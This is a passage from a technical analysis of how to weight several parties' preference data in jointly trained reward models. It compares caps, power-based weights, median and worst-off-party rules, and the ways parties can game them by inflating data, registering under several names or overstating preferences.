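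Later papers look for better limits. *Smoothly Bounding User Contributions in Differential Privacy* (Epasto, Mahdian and colleagues, 2020) proposes a smooth limit in place of a hard threshold. *Algorithms for bounding contribution for histogram estimation under user-level privacy* (2022) gives a way to choose a ceiling for counts, with an error at most twice the best achievable when the range of possible values is bounded. *Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation* (2025) finds the limit with the smallest worst-case error for an average, without assumptions about the data's distribution. *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024) reports that choosing a limit remains a problem in practice and that enforcing one requires records of who contributed what. A project that deletes those records to protect its annotators can therefore no longer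 enforce a limit.

In all this work, bias means a departure from the data-proportional result. The parties to a joint model may object to that result and want a ceiling because it produces the departure. They also have little need for privacy noise at the level of whole parties if everyone knows who took part. Without that noise, a lower ceiling only increases the sampling error. The random-effects weights balance that error against differences between parties, and they level off gradually instead of stopping at a fixed volume. Neither these weights nor the privacy results address who wins when the parties disagree.

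### A ceiling that leaves D and E without power

Suppose the project sets the ceiling at 250,000, just above B's volume. Only A's count changes, from 480,000 to 250,000. The total falls to 770,000, so a response needs more than 385,000 to win.

A and B have 490,000 between them, A and C have 410,000, and B and C have 400,000, so any two of these three parties can win without help. A response that only one of them favours loses even if D and E support it, since even A, D and E together have just 370,000. The outcome therefore depends entirely on A, B and C.

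The ceiling raises D's weight from 8 to 10.4 percent and E's from 4 to 5.2 percent, yet it makes both null parties. Their Penrose–Banzhaf power, the probability that a party's vote decides the outcome if the others vote by coin toss, falls from 0.125 to 0. A's power falls from 0.875 to 0.5, and B's and C's rise from 0.125 to 0.5, because each of the three now decides the outcome whenever the other two disagree.

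Before the cap, D and E had power only because B and C needed both of them to defeat A. The cap cuts A to roughly B's size, so B and C no longer need anyone else to defeat it.

More generally, power over a choice between two responses changes in jumps, and only when some combination of parties starts or stops outweighing the rest. *Influence in Weighted Committees* calls two sets of weights equivalent if they always produce the same winner. With five parties and no ties, there are only seven kinds of weighted majority vote if we ignore which party fills which role, according to sequence *A001532* in OEIS, an online encyclopedia of number sequences.

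Weight and power can move in opposite directions in many other voting bodies. Fischer and Schotter (1978), in *The inevitability of the "paradox of redistribution"*, proved that when a body with enough members reallocates its votes, some member can always lose weight and gain power. This happened in up to 30 percent of cases in their simulations. At least among small bodies, it happened more often as the number of members grew.

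### The schemes compared

Raising each party's volume to a power below 1 is a smoother alternative to a ceiling. The usual version is temperature-based sampling, which Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*. It raises each dataset's share to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature T of 1 leaves the shares proportional to volume, a temperature of 2 makes them proportional to the square root of volume, and very high temperatures make them nearly equal. Three models trained on many languages, with far less text in some than in others, used this method. Multilingual BERT used a temperature of 1.43, an exponent of about 0.7, and XLM-R and mT5 used 3.33, an exponent of about 0.3. In the T5 experiments, a temperature of 2 was the best of the three tested for most tasks.

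The table applies these schemes to the five parties, assuming that there are two responses, beta is low and each party holds a single view. The last column shows how many equally weighted comparisons would give the same precision if all the parties agreed.

| Scheme | D's weight | E's weight | Power of A | B | C | D | E | Equivalent comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-proportional | 8.0% | 4.0% | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1,000,000 |
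| Ceiling of 400,000 | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 992,000 |
| Ceiling of 300,000 | 9.8% | 4.9% | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 950,000 |
| Ceiling of 250,000 | 10.4% | 5.2% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 912,000 |
| Ceiling of 160,000 | 13.3% | 6.7% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 818,000 |
| Ceiling of 80,000 | 22.2% | 11.1% | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 648,000 |
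| Volume to the power 0.7 | 11.2% | 6.9% | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 950,000 |
| Square root of volume | 13.7% | 9.7% | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 853,000 |
| Volume to the power 0.3 | 16.3% | 13.2% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 718,000 |
| Per-party | 20.0% | 20.0% | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 500,000 |

Each lower ceiling gives E more weight, but E's power disappears at a ceiling of 440,000, returns at 360,000, disappears again at 280,000 and triples at 120,000. Smooth formulas have the same problem. An exponent of 0.7 raises E's weight from 4 to 6.9 percent but makes E a null party.

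Power changes in jumps as the ceiling on weights moves, so similar rules can give different results. If no party may hold more than 40 percent of the total weight, the ceiling is about 347,000, and D and E keep their power of 0.125. Lowering the limit to a third brings the ceiling down to 260,000, and both lose that power.

Chen and colleagues also describe UniMax, a method that gives every dataset an equal share but limits how often training may repeat it. Suppose the five parties' model trains on a million comparisons, counting repeats, and each comparison may be used at most twice. D then supplies 160,000 of the million, E supplies 80,000, and A, B and C split the remaining 760,000 equally. Any two of A, B and C together have 50.7 percent of the weight, so D is a null party even though it has 16 percent.

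Two schemes with the same distribution of power can differ a good deal in precision. A ceiling of 300,000 gives every party exactly the power it would have under square-root weights, but with the precision of 950,000 comparisons instead of 853,000. A ceiling of 100,000 would give all five parties equal power on two-response questions, as equal per-party weights do, but with the precision of 720,000 comparisons instead of 500,000.

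### When weight still counts

These jumps are sharp only when beta is low. The next table shows the average change in a response's frequency when a party switches sides, first without a ceiling and then with a ceiling of 250,000. As before, the reference model gives the two responses equally often.

| Party | Beta 1 | Beta 0.1 | Beta 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 → 32.5 points | 86 → 52 points | 87.5 → 50 points |
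| B | 24 → 31.2 points | 14 → 48 points | 12.5 → 50 points |
| C | 16 → 20.8 points | 14 → 42 points | 12.5 → 50 points |
| D | 8 → 10.4 points | 11 → 8 points | 12.5 → 0 points |
| E | 4 → 5.2 points | 6 → 6 points | 12.5 → 0 points |

At a beta of 1, the ceiling takes influence from A and gives some to everyone else, as its designers would expect. At 0.01, D and E lose all their influence. At 0.1, D loses about a third of its influence, E's hardly changes, and B's and C's roughly triple. With a beta in the usual range, D and E would therefore keep some influence, but the ceiling would mostly help the middle-sized parties.

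Adding a third response can also restore the small parties' power, because reward models then follow the Borda count. In an example with the ceiling still at 250,000, A and E rank three responses X, Y, Z, while B ranks them Y, Z, X and C ranks them Z, X, Y. A first place earns two points per counted comparison and a second place earns one, so these four parties give X 740,000 points, Y 770,000 and Z 560,000. D can make X win by ranking it first and Y second, or make Y win by reversing them. But if the developers keep only the majority's choice on each pair, D and E are null parties again, because any two of A, B and C are enough to decide a pair.

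Disagreement within a party matters too. If A's comparisons split 60 to 40, D can decide between B and C even with the ceiling at 250,000.

The project should therefore calculate power before it sets a ceiling, which takes a few minutes with five parties. If the model will often choose among three or more responses, the project should do the calculation with rankings as well. If beta is not very low, it should also measure how far each party can move a response's frequency.

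The parties should repeat the calculation whenever volumes change, and avoid a ceiling close to a point where power jumps. With a ceiling of 250,000, D and E have no power on two-response questions until together they supply more than 150,000 comparisons, 30,000 more than they do now. With a ceiling of 300,000, they already have some power, but would lose it if their combined volume fell from 120,000 to below 100,000.

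## Medians and rules that favour the worst-off party

Instead of capping the weights that go into an average, a server can replace the average itself. Engineers often use medians to guard against faulty or hostile participants, because a median limits how far one extreme contribution can move the result. Researchers concerned about neglected groups use rules that track how well the model serves each party and favour the one it serves worst.

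### The weighted median

The weighted median is the value at which the parties' weights, added in order from the lowest value to the highest, first reach half of the total. Suppose that after each party trains, one model parameter is 0.2 for E, 0.3 for D, 0.4 for C, 0.5 for B and 0.9 for A. With data-proportional weights, the running total is 4, 12, 28 and then 52 percent, so the median is B's 0.5. The weighted average is 0.65.

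If a fault makes A send 100 instead of 0.9, the average jumps to 48.2, but the median is still 0.5. If E sends 100, the average rises to 4.6 and the median moves to 0.9, because E's value has gone from the lowest to the highest and its weight has moved with it. As long as the faulty party has less than half the weight, the median stays within the range of the other parties' values.

A party with more than half the weight is a dictator, because the median is always its value. The parties with lower values have less than half the weight, and adding the dictator's weight takes the total past half. A has 48 percent, so it is not quite a dictator, but its value is still the median whenever at least one other party lies on each side of it. When A is at either end, the median is the value of its nearest neighbour.

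If every order of the five values is equally likely, A's value is the median 60 percent of the time and each of the other four parties' values is the median 10 percent of the time. These are the parties' Shapley–Shubik indices, because the same running total identifies both the median and the pivotal party. Under the ceiling of 250,000 comparisons, D's and E's values would never be the median.

A departure can also create a dictator. If B, C or D left the project, A's share would rise above half. If E left, A would have exactly half.

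The server can take the median of each model parameter separately, or it can use the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest weighted sum of distances to the parties' updates. A party with a weight w above half is a dictator under the geometric median too, because moving the point a distance d away from that party's update adds wd to the sum and subtracts at most (1 − w)d through the other parties' distances.

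When each party has its own reward model, the server can compare two responses by subtracting each party's score for the second from its score for the first, then taking the weighted median of these gaps. The median is positive if parties with more than half the weight prefer the first response, so the result is weighted majority rule again. A gap of 0.1 from E helps the first response as much as a gap of 10.

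### Medians in hospital consortia

Malkani compared eight rules on three medical datasets, in 54,214 training runs.

| Task | Members | Largest share of training data | Smallest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing heart disease | 4 hospitals | Cleveland, 40.9% | Switzerland, 6.2% |
| Predicting breast cancer survival | 6 regions | US Northeast, 28.6% | Canada, 4.6% |
| Classifying skin lesions | 6 centres | 53.4% | 1.9% |

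The baseline was ordinary averaging. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest. Centred clipping shortens any update too far from a reference point, then averages. Krum uses the single update closest to its neighbours, Multi-Krum averages several such updates, and Bulyan combines Krum's selection with trimming. The other two of the eight methods are the median and the geometric median. Krum and Multi-Krum need at least five members to guard against one faulty member, and Bulyan needs at least seven, so Bulyan could not run on any of these datasets.

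Malkani tested each rule with equal weights and with weights proportional to the number of patients or images. Krum does not use weights, so its two versions are identical.

On the skin images, the centre with 53.4 percent of the data had practically all the influence under the weighted median and the weighted geometric median. The second-largest centre's accuracy on its own images was 74.3 percent under weighted averaging and 43.1 percent under the weighted median. Malkani also left out each centre in turn, trained models on the remaining centres' data, and tested them on the absent centre's images. Under these two median rules, the five smaller centres lost only 0.0 to 0.7 points by leaving, because their data had made almost no difference. Across all the rules, the largest loss any centre had from leaving was 42 points.

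No hospital in the heart data has more than half the patients, yet weights still caused trouble there.

| Rule | Equal weights: average accuracy | Equal weights: worst-served hospital | Weights by patients: average accuracy | Weights by patients: worst-served hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 70.9% | 66.6% | 74.3% | 63.0% |
| Median | 72.8% | 69.8% | 73.8% | 58.8% |
| Geometric median | 70.1% | 65.8% | 74.5% | 63.4% |
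| Centred clipping | 73.4% | 70.7% | 74.7% | 61.6% |

Giving large hospitals more weight in training raised average accuracy under every rule but lowered accuracy at the worst-served hospital. The average also weights hospitals by their number of test patients, so it favours this kind of training.

Under the weighted median, Switzerland's influence was exactly zero, as a voting power calculation predicts. The four hospitals have 199, 172, 85 and 30 training patients, and Switzerland is the smallest. Any two of the other three hold more than half of the total, so Switzerland's value can never be the median. It is therefore a null party, like D and E under the ceiling of 250,000.

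With equal weights, the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and centred clipping tended to discount whichever member sent the most unusual updates. In the heart data this was Switzerland, the smallest hospital, which had 49 to 66 percent of an equal share of the influence. In the skin data it was the largest centre, which had less than half of an equal share under the two medians. The smallest skin centre's accuracy on its own images rose from 76.6 percent under averaging to 91.3 percent under the geometric median. On the breast cancer data, Krum gave Canada, with 40 patients, 4.4 times an equal share. The resulting model ordered 69 percent of patient pairs correctly, against 82 percent for averaging.

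Malkani also had hospitals send corrupted updates. When the largest skin centre did so, accuracy under the weighted median fell by 36.5 points, of which 11.4 came from losing the centre's honest data and the rest from the attack. Under the unweighted median, accuracy fell by 7.5 points, of which 3.8 came from losing the honest data. Malkani advises projects to keep size weights out of the step that filters updates, and found unweighted centred clipping the best overall compromise.

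These models were small, mostly linear or logistic, and the skin classifier was a single trained layer on top of a fixed network. They were also trained to predict diagnoses and outcomes, which have correct answers, so researchers can measure whether discounting an unusual update helps. In preference training, an unweighted median would discount a minority most on the questions where its preferences differ from the majority's.

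### Raising the lowest score

Other rules look at how satisfied each party is. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train the policy to maximise the score of the least satisfied group:

minₖ Fₖ(π) − β × KL(π, π₀)

where Fₖ(π) is the average score that group k's reward model gives the policy's responses. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average and updates the policy to raise that group's score. Volume does not appear in the formula, although a group with little data will have a less accurate reward model.

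If nobody has recorded who belongs to which group, the algorithm first infers the groups by fitting several reward models and assigning each person to one, as Kim and colleagues do with clients. In the larger experiment, with two simulated groups, the algorithm had placed everyone in the right group after four rounds.

Ranking responses by the parties' minimum score, unlike ranking them by the average, depends on what a score of zero means for each party. Bradley–Terry data determine only the gaps between a party's scores, so subtracting 5 from all of E's scores fits E's comparisons just as well. The average would still rank the responses in the same order, but E would now look like the worst-off party whatever the model did. A project therefore has to decide what zero means for each party before it can say who is worst off.

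Chakraborty and colleagues also tested data-proportional pooling, which is rare in this literature. They trained ordinary reward models on two groups with opposed preferences, simulated by GPT-4, and varied the number of people in each group. They then trained a policy on each reward model and used GPT-4 to judge how often each group would prefer the policy's answers to the starting model's.

| Training | Reward accuracy, larger group | Reward accuracy, smaller group | Win rate, larger group | Win rate, smaller group |
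|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Pooled, 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Pooled, 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| Pooled, 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

Most of the smaller group's loss came as the data ratio rose from 1:1 to 2:1. Further growth in the larger group's share made little difference. This looks much more like majority rule than influence in proportion to data.

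MaxMin seems to have been trained on an even split, so the fair comparison is with the first row. There its advantage for the second group was 8 points, compared with 2 and 3 points for two other pairs of groups. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, so differences this small don't mean much. The gap between MaxMin and the unequal pools is larger, but part of it comes from the even split.

Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much a group loses under a single reward model. The bound is proportional to 1 − η, where η is the group's share of the data, and to how distinctive the group's preferences are. Distinctive preferences can therefore raise the bound more than a small share of the data does. If A and E were equally distinctive, E's bound would be less than twice A's, since 1 − η is 0.96 for E and 0.52 for A.

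*MPO* (2025) lists the practical drawbacks of the method. Competing objectives make training unstable, and fitting several reward models is expensive.

Kim and colleagues provide another test of weighting by volume. They simulated 40 clients with equal amounts of data, so drawing clients at random weighted each group by its total volume. Balanced draws helped greatly after ten local steps but gave no advantage after 80. By then, following 400 rounds of joint training, both methods reached about 94 percent accuracy. With the real annotators of Reddit summaries, balancing the groups raised accuracy after local training by 0.9 to 1.8 points, depending on the model, but accuracy varied far more between annotators. The weights used in joint training may therefore matter little when parties can adapt their own copies for long enough.

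### Between the average and the minimum

Park and colleagues proposed a family of rules in 2024 that runs from the minimum through the average to the maximum. A single number α selects the rule. For N parties with scores rₖ, the combined score is

(1/α) × log((1/N) Σₖ exp(αrₖ))

At α = 0 the formula becomes the plain average. The result approaches the lowest score as α goes to minus infinity and the highest as α goes to infinity.

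If party k's score rises slightly, the combined score rises by exp(αrₖ) / Σⱼ exp(αrⱼ) times as much. This derivative measures party k's influence. Suppose E gives a response 0.2 and the other four parties give it 0.8. The table shows E's influence, first with equal weights (1/N) and then with data-proportional weights.

| α | E's influence, equal weights | E's influence, data-proportional weights |
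|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 20% | 4% |
| −1 | 31% | 7% |
| −5 | 83% | 46% |
| −10 | 99% | 94% |

A strongly negative α can therefore override a twelvefold difference in data. If a project debates its weights at length but leaves α to an engineer, the engineer makes the more important decision.

Srewa and colleagues replace the fixed α with a separate weight for each party, which changes during training. The server keeps a running record hₖ of each party's past scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, and sets

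αₖ = exp((1 − hₖ)/0.1) / Σⱼ exp((1 − hⱼ)/0.1)

Parties with low past scores get high weights αₖ, and the combined reward is log((1/N) Σₖ exp(αₖrₖ)). If the parties' scores are similar, the server uses the plain average instead. It measures similarity with an index that averages 1/(1 + v²) over the questions, where v is the standard deviation of the parties' scores divided by their mean.

In this first version, the server switched to the plain average whenever the index reached 0.9. That threshold is easy to reach, since four parties scoring 0.8 and one scoring 0.6 give an index of 0.989. This probably explains why the adaptive rule and the average often gave identical results. When the task was to rank survey answers as each country would, the adaptive rule raised the average country's score from 0.58 to 0.61 on one measure, but the worst-served country scored 0.45, compared with 0.47 under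 plain averaging.

*APPA*, by the same team, raised the threshold to 0.99 and tested three small models. The parties were countries in one dataset and American demographic groups in another. The table gives the worst-served country's score on the ranking task.

| Model | Before training | Average | Minimum | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.434 | 0.359 | 0.420 | 0.461 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.351 | 0.417 | 0.431 | 0.487 |
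| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.277 | 0.353 | 0.409 | 0.429 |

The paper's headline improvement of up to 28 percent over averaging for the worst-served group matches the first row, where 0.461 is 28 percent more than 0.359. Averaging had left that country worse off than before training, so most of the 28 percent gain reverses that loss. The gain over the untrained model is 6 percent. Among American groups, the differences on the ranking task were small, and the minimum rule gave the worst-served group slightly better results for two of the three models.

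In the country ranking task, on all three models, the adaptive rule produced a higher average score than training to maximise the average, and a higher minimum score than training to maximise the minimum. This is surprising, because a policy should do best on the measure it was trained to maximise. Training had probably stopped well short of what the simpler rules could achieve, so part of the adaptive rule's advantage may be that policies learn from it more easily.

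Both studies compare the adaptive rule with an average that gives every country or group the same weight. They do not show how it would compare with data-proportional weighting, under which small parties would start from a weaker position.

### What a hard-to-please party gains

For the medicine question with its original two responses, suppose that each party scores its preferred response 1 and the other 0, and that there is no penalty for departing from the reference model. If the policy gives the considerations with probability p, A and E each average a score of p, and B, C and D each average 1 − p. The lower of these averages is highest when p is 50 percent, whatever the parties' data volumes.

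If E is harder to please and scores its preferred response only 0.4, its average becomes 0.4p, and the minimum is highest when 0.4p = 1 − p, so p is 71 percent. If E's top score were 0.1, p would be 91 percent. E raises p by using the lower part of the scale, without changing its preference or supplying more data. A also benefits because it agrees with E.

A party that scores every response low causes a different problem. If E scores both responses 0.1, E is the worst-off party at any p between 10 and 90 percent, and no change within that range helps it. The penalty then holds the policy at the reference model, so the other four parties' data has no effect because one party is indifferent between the responses. Adaptive weights avoid this deadlock because every party keeps some weight, but they still give more weight to parties with low scores. If E's past scores average 0.6 and everyone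 else's average 0.8, E gets 65 percent of the adaptive weight and the others get 9 percent each. If E's scores stay low whatever the model does, E keeps that weight.

In the experiments with survey data, a low score means instead that the model's answers poorly match those a country's people are predicted to give. Countries with unusual opinions are therefore the most likely to score low. Adaptive rules raise their weight, whereas unweighted medians lower the weight of unusual parties. Choosing between these rules means choosing how to treat dissent, even if the people running the project present the choice as a matter of robustness or fairness.

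One remedy is to divide each party's score by the best score it could get from any allowed policy. E's 0.4p becomes p again, and the policy returns to 50 percent. But the scaled scores no longer reflect real differences in how much a response matters. Scores would range from 0 to 1 both for a clinic that expects patients to die and for a company that finds a phrase slightly awkward. Parties can also lower their scores deliberately, so they may be tempted to exploit any rule based on satisfaction.

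### Giving different users different answers

A project can avoid some of these choices by not settling on one response. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, by Kim and colleagues, proposes a policy that gives each response roughly as often as people rank it first. Comparisons do not directly show how many people rank a response first, but they set an upper limit. Anyone who ranks a response first prefers it to every rival, so the share of such people cannot exceed the response's lowest win rate, u. The policy gives each response with probability u divided by the sum of all the u values.

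In the medicine example with the combined response, u is 52 percent for the considerations, 48 percent for the combined response and 0 for the doctor response. The policy gives each response with exactly that probability, which is also the share of weight that ranks it first. The method needs no record of which party made which comparison. However, it uses the shares in the data as they are, so when raw comparisons are pooled, each party's share of the "population" is its share of the comparisons.

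The limits are sometimes loose. Suppose B, C and D like the doctor response best and the combined response second, while A and E keep their ranking. The values of u become 52 for the considerations and 48 for each of the others, for a total of 148. The considerations then appear 35 percent of the time instead of 52, and the combined response appears 32 percent of the time although nobody ranks it first. Many people would like that outcome, but it arises only because information is missing. The paper proves that when there are many responses, no method based on pairwise comparisons can guarantee close proportionality.

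Only first choices count towards the guarantee, so a hard-to-please party gains nothing from giving low scores. The guarantee does make the policy's choices less popular. In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, standard training chose films that people preferred to a random one 78 percent of the time, but it gave some groups' favourites no chance of being chosen. The proportional policy's figure was 60 percent, but every favourite got at least 49 percent of its proportional share. With language models the benefit was less consistent. On questions about the expertise of answers, the guaranteed fraction of each group's share rose only from 13 to 14 percent.

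A proportional policy still gives some users a response that suits someone else. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) instead considers a policy that uses information about which groups a user belongs to. In a simple example, two types of user are equally common, and each gets a benefit of 1 from the response it prefers and 0 from the response the other type prefers. Any policy that treats everyone alike has an average benefit of one half, but a policy that uses the user's type can reach 1.

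One user may be a patient of E's clinics, a customer of A and a Polish speaker, so a project cannot simply train a separate policy for each group. The algorithm keeps a mixture of responses for each group and gives each user a weighted blend of their groups' mixtures. After each comparison, it updates the mixtures for that user's groups. If a group's own mixture keeps beating the blended policy among the group's members, its weight in the blend grows. This also favours badly served groups, but it relies on which response people prefer, so uniformly low scores bring no advantage.

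The guarantee is that, for every group, no fixed mixture of responses is much more popular with the group's members than the responses the policy gives them. The margin of error shrinks as the group supplies more comparisons, so data volume still affects how precisely the policy fits a party. But A's data no longer outweighs E's when the user belongs only to E.

Brodkey and colleagues tested this on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They measured distortion, here the benefit a group could get from its own best fixed mixture divided by the benefit it did get. The worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08 with the group-conditioned policy and 1.28 with Nash learning, which serves everyone the same mixture. Picking a coffee uniformly at random scored 1.12, so the worst-off group would have done better with no training than with training on the whole population's preferences. In a second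 test, which used a language model's ratings of six explanations of why the sky is blue, the group-conditioned policy scored 1.07 and Nash learning 1.36. Random choice was much worse at 1.74 because two of the explanations were wrong. Both tests were exploratory, and the team chose the coffee groups partly by judgement after seeing some of the data.

The method requires knowing which groups a user belongs to when the user asks a question, and people may not want to reveal information about their health or politics. It also does not help the parties with questions that need one answer for everyone. For example, whether a dose is safe does not depend on which party recruited the patient. If E's patients and A's customers ask how to treat a third person, that person also has an interest in the answer and may belong to neither group.

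## Inflated data, split parties and exaggerated preferences

Rules that favour the worst-off party give parties a reason to report low scores. Parties can game the other schemes too, because each scheme relies on something parties report about themselves: how much data they have, whether they are a single party, or how strongly they prefer one response to another.

### Inventing comparisons

Under data-proportional weighting, A needs just over 40,000 more comparisons, an increase of about 8 percent, to pass half of the total and become a dictator on questions with two responses. If B added the same number instead, B, C and D together would outweigh A and E. This would double the power of each of B, C and D from 0.125 to 0.25, cut A's from 0.875 to 0.75 and make E a null party. Honest parties lose weight whenever others inflate their data. If the other four doubled their counts, E's share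 would fall from 4 to 2 percent.

In federated training, unlike pooled training, the server may receive only a count of each client's records, not the records themselves. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, point out that clients are usually weighted by dataset sizes that they declare and the server cannot check. They simulated 20 clients that trained an image classifier together. Honest clients had 2,500 images each, while dishonest ones had 100 but received the same weight. With eight dishonest clients, accuracy fell by about 20 percent under two rules designed to filter out bad updates. Cruder attacks, such as swapping the labels on images, reduced accuracy by only 2 to 5 percent.

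Shi and colleagues expect a server to detect a client that claims far more data than everyone else, but an extra 40,000 comparisons from A would hardly stand out. If E claimed 480,000 comparisons and nobody objected, its declared weight would rise from 4 to 33 percent. The FedNova correction for unequal local training also depends on a self-reported number, because the server divides each update by the number of training steps the party reports. A party that takes 15,000 steps and reports 1,250 makes its update count twelve times as much as it should.

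Real records can also take little human labour to produce. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 million comparisons and trained reward models on 26 million of them. People helped to check and label data in a first stage of about a million comparisons. After that, language models and a reward model did all the labelling and filtering. The 40,000 that A needs would be a thousandth of that collection.

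Machine-made comparisons can be useful. The largest of these reward models beat every other open one on seven benchmarks. In the first stage, the language models also received similar human-labelled comparisons before labelling a new one, so A could argue that a model used this way merely extends its annotators' judgement. But the volume of A's data would then depend on how much computing it could buy.

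A party may supply machine-made comparisons without knowing it. Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that answers surveys as coherently as a person, and describes it in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) write that survey participants already use such agents to earn a few dollars, in a commentary on *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026).

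The share of machine-made responses seems to vary greatly between suppliers. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16 percent of 400 from a thirteenth. Prolific, a survey company, funded the study and built the detector. Two parties that hire annotators through different firms could therefore have very different amounts of machine-made data, even if both are honest.

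A ceiling removes the reward only for inflating data beyond it. With a ceiling of 250,000 comparisons, more data would not help A, but D and E could still invent enough comparisons to stop being null parties. Per-party weighting removes the reward for inflation completely but gives parties a reason to register more than once.

### Registering more than once

If A registers as five parties under per-party weighting, it holds five of nine equal shares, or 55.6 percent, and becomes a dictator. E could do the same with 8,000 comparisons under each name.

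Splitting also defeats a cap. The table shows the weights under a ceiling of 80,000.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody splits | 22.2% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| A registers as six parties | 63.2% | 10.5% | 10.5% | 10.5% | 5.3% |
| B and C also split, into three and two | 48% | 24% | 16% | 8% | 4% |

If only A splits, it gets more weight than it would with no cap, because all of A's comparisons count while the cap still removes 160,000 of B's and 80,000 of C's. Splitting into four names is enough to give A more than half the weight, and the same is true under square-root weights. Once B and C split as well, the cap no longer affects anyone, and the weights are again proportional to data.

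Economists know this problem from bankruptcy, where creditors claim more than the estate can pay. Under the constrained equal awards rule, each creditor receives its claim or a fixed amount, whichever is smaller, much like a party under a ceiling. *Bi-Compositional Division Rules* (2026) shows that a creditor with a claim of 2 can gain under this rule by splitting it into two claims of 1.

Only data-proportional weights are neutral to splitting and merging. Barry O'Neill proved the equivalent result for bankruptcy claims in 1982 (recounted in Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents*, 2026). The proof for weights is short. It assumes that the weights add up to 1, that they depend on the parties' volumes and not their names, and that merging or splitting never changes a group's total weight.

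1. Let every party except one merge. Their total weight stays the same, so the remaining party's weight does too. A party's weight therefore depends only on its own volume n and the total N. Call it w(n).
2. Let two parties with volumes a and b merge. Their combined weight stays the same, so w(a + b) = w(a) + w(b).
3. Building up a volume of n one comparison at a time gives w(n) = n × w(1). A single party with all N comparisons would have a weight of 1, so w(1) = 1/N and w(n) = n/N.

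If the project counts doubtful comparisons as fractions, the proof also needs the fact that any rule which adds up in this way and has bounded values must be linear. *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems* (2026) uses this fact for bankruptcy claims.

Some rules that discourage splitting are still not neutral, because they reward merging. Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, study how Bitcoin should reward the people who contribute computing power to it. They show that rewards proportional to the square of a contribution never favour splitting but do favour merging, while square-root rewards do the opposite. Federated averaging with uncorrected local steps can produce squared weights. In that case, merging B, C, D and E into one client would raise their combined share of the effective weight from 28 to 54 percent.

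No rule based on volume alone can resist both inflation and splitting. If five parties have 40,000 comparisons each, each party has 20 percent of the weight. If one of them then reports 80,000, a rule that resists inflation still gives it no more than 20 percent. But if that party instead registers as two parties with 40,000 each, there are six equal parties and it controls two of them, or 33 percent of the weight.

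A project could subtract a fixed number of comparisons from every registered party's volume, so that a party that splits loses that number again for each extra name. With a deduction of 20,000, no party gains by splitting. But E would lose half its volume and A only 4 percent, which would raise A's weight to 51.1 percent and make it a dictator.

### When splitting loses power

Under data-proportional weighting, A keeps 48 percent of the weight however many names it uses, and its power stays the same if it submits the same preferences under every name. Its power can change if the names come to represent groups that act independently, for example because A turns its divisions into subsidiaries with their own annotators.

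*False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) studies members that split their votes between two names, each counted as a separate voter. It adds up the two names' power indices, which makes sense when a group shares out money according to those indices. In one example, three members have two votes each and a decision needs all six. Splitting in two raises a member's combined share of the power from a third to a half, because each of the four names now has a veto. If five votes are enough, the same split cuts the member's combined Shapley–Shubik index from a third to a sixth.

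When one of five members splits in two, its Shapley–Shubik index can rise to at most 1.67 times its original value, and it can also fall to a third of that value. According to *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (2021), even if several large members split at once, they cannot raise their joint index above double their share of the weight.

If A split into two independent halves, its index would fall from 0.6 to a combined 0.467, or 0.233 for each half, because B would be as large as either of them. A dictator can lose more, as in an example from Aziz and colleagues' paper where one of 20 members has 40 votes and the others have one each. If the large member splits into two names with 20 votes each, their combined share of the total Penrose–Banzhaf power drops from 100 to 36 percent.

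A party that registers under several names avoids this loss if it keeps control of all of them. The results are therefore more useful as a warning to companies that plan to actually split up than as a protection against fake registrations.

### Overstating a preference

When the server averages the parties' scores, a party can gain by exaggerating how much it prefers a response. Suppose that on the medicine question each party scores its preferred response 1 point above the other. With data-proportional weights, the response that gives considerations leads by an average of 0.04. If B reports a gap of 1.2 instead of 1, the response that sends the user to a doctor takes the lead.

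The next table shows how large a gap each party must report to outweigh all the others when they report a gap of 1 in the opposite direction.

| Party | Weight | Gap it must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 48% | 1.08 |
| B | 24% | 3.17 |
| C | 16% | 5.25 |
| D | 8% | 11.5 |
| E | 4% | 24 |

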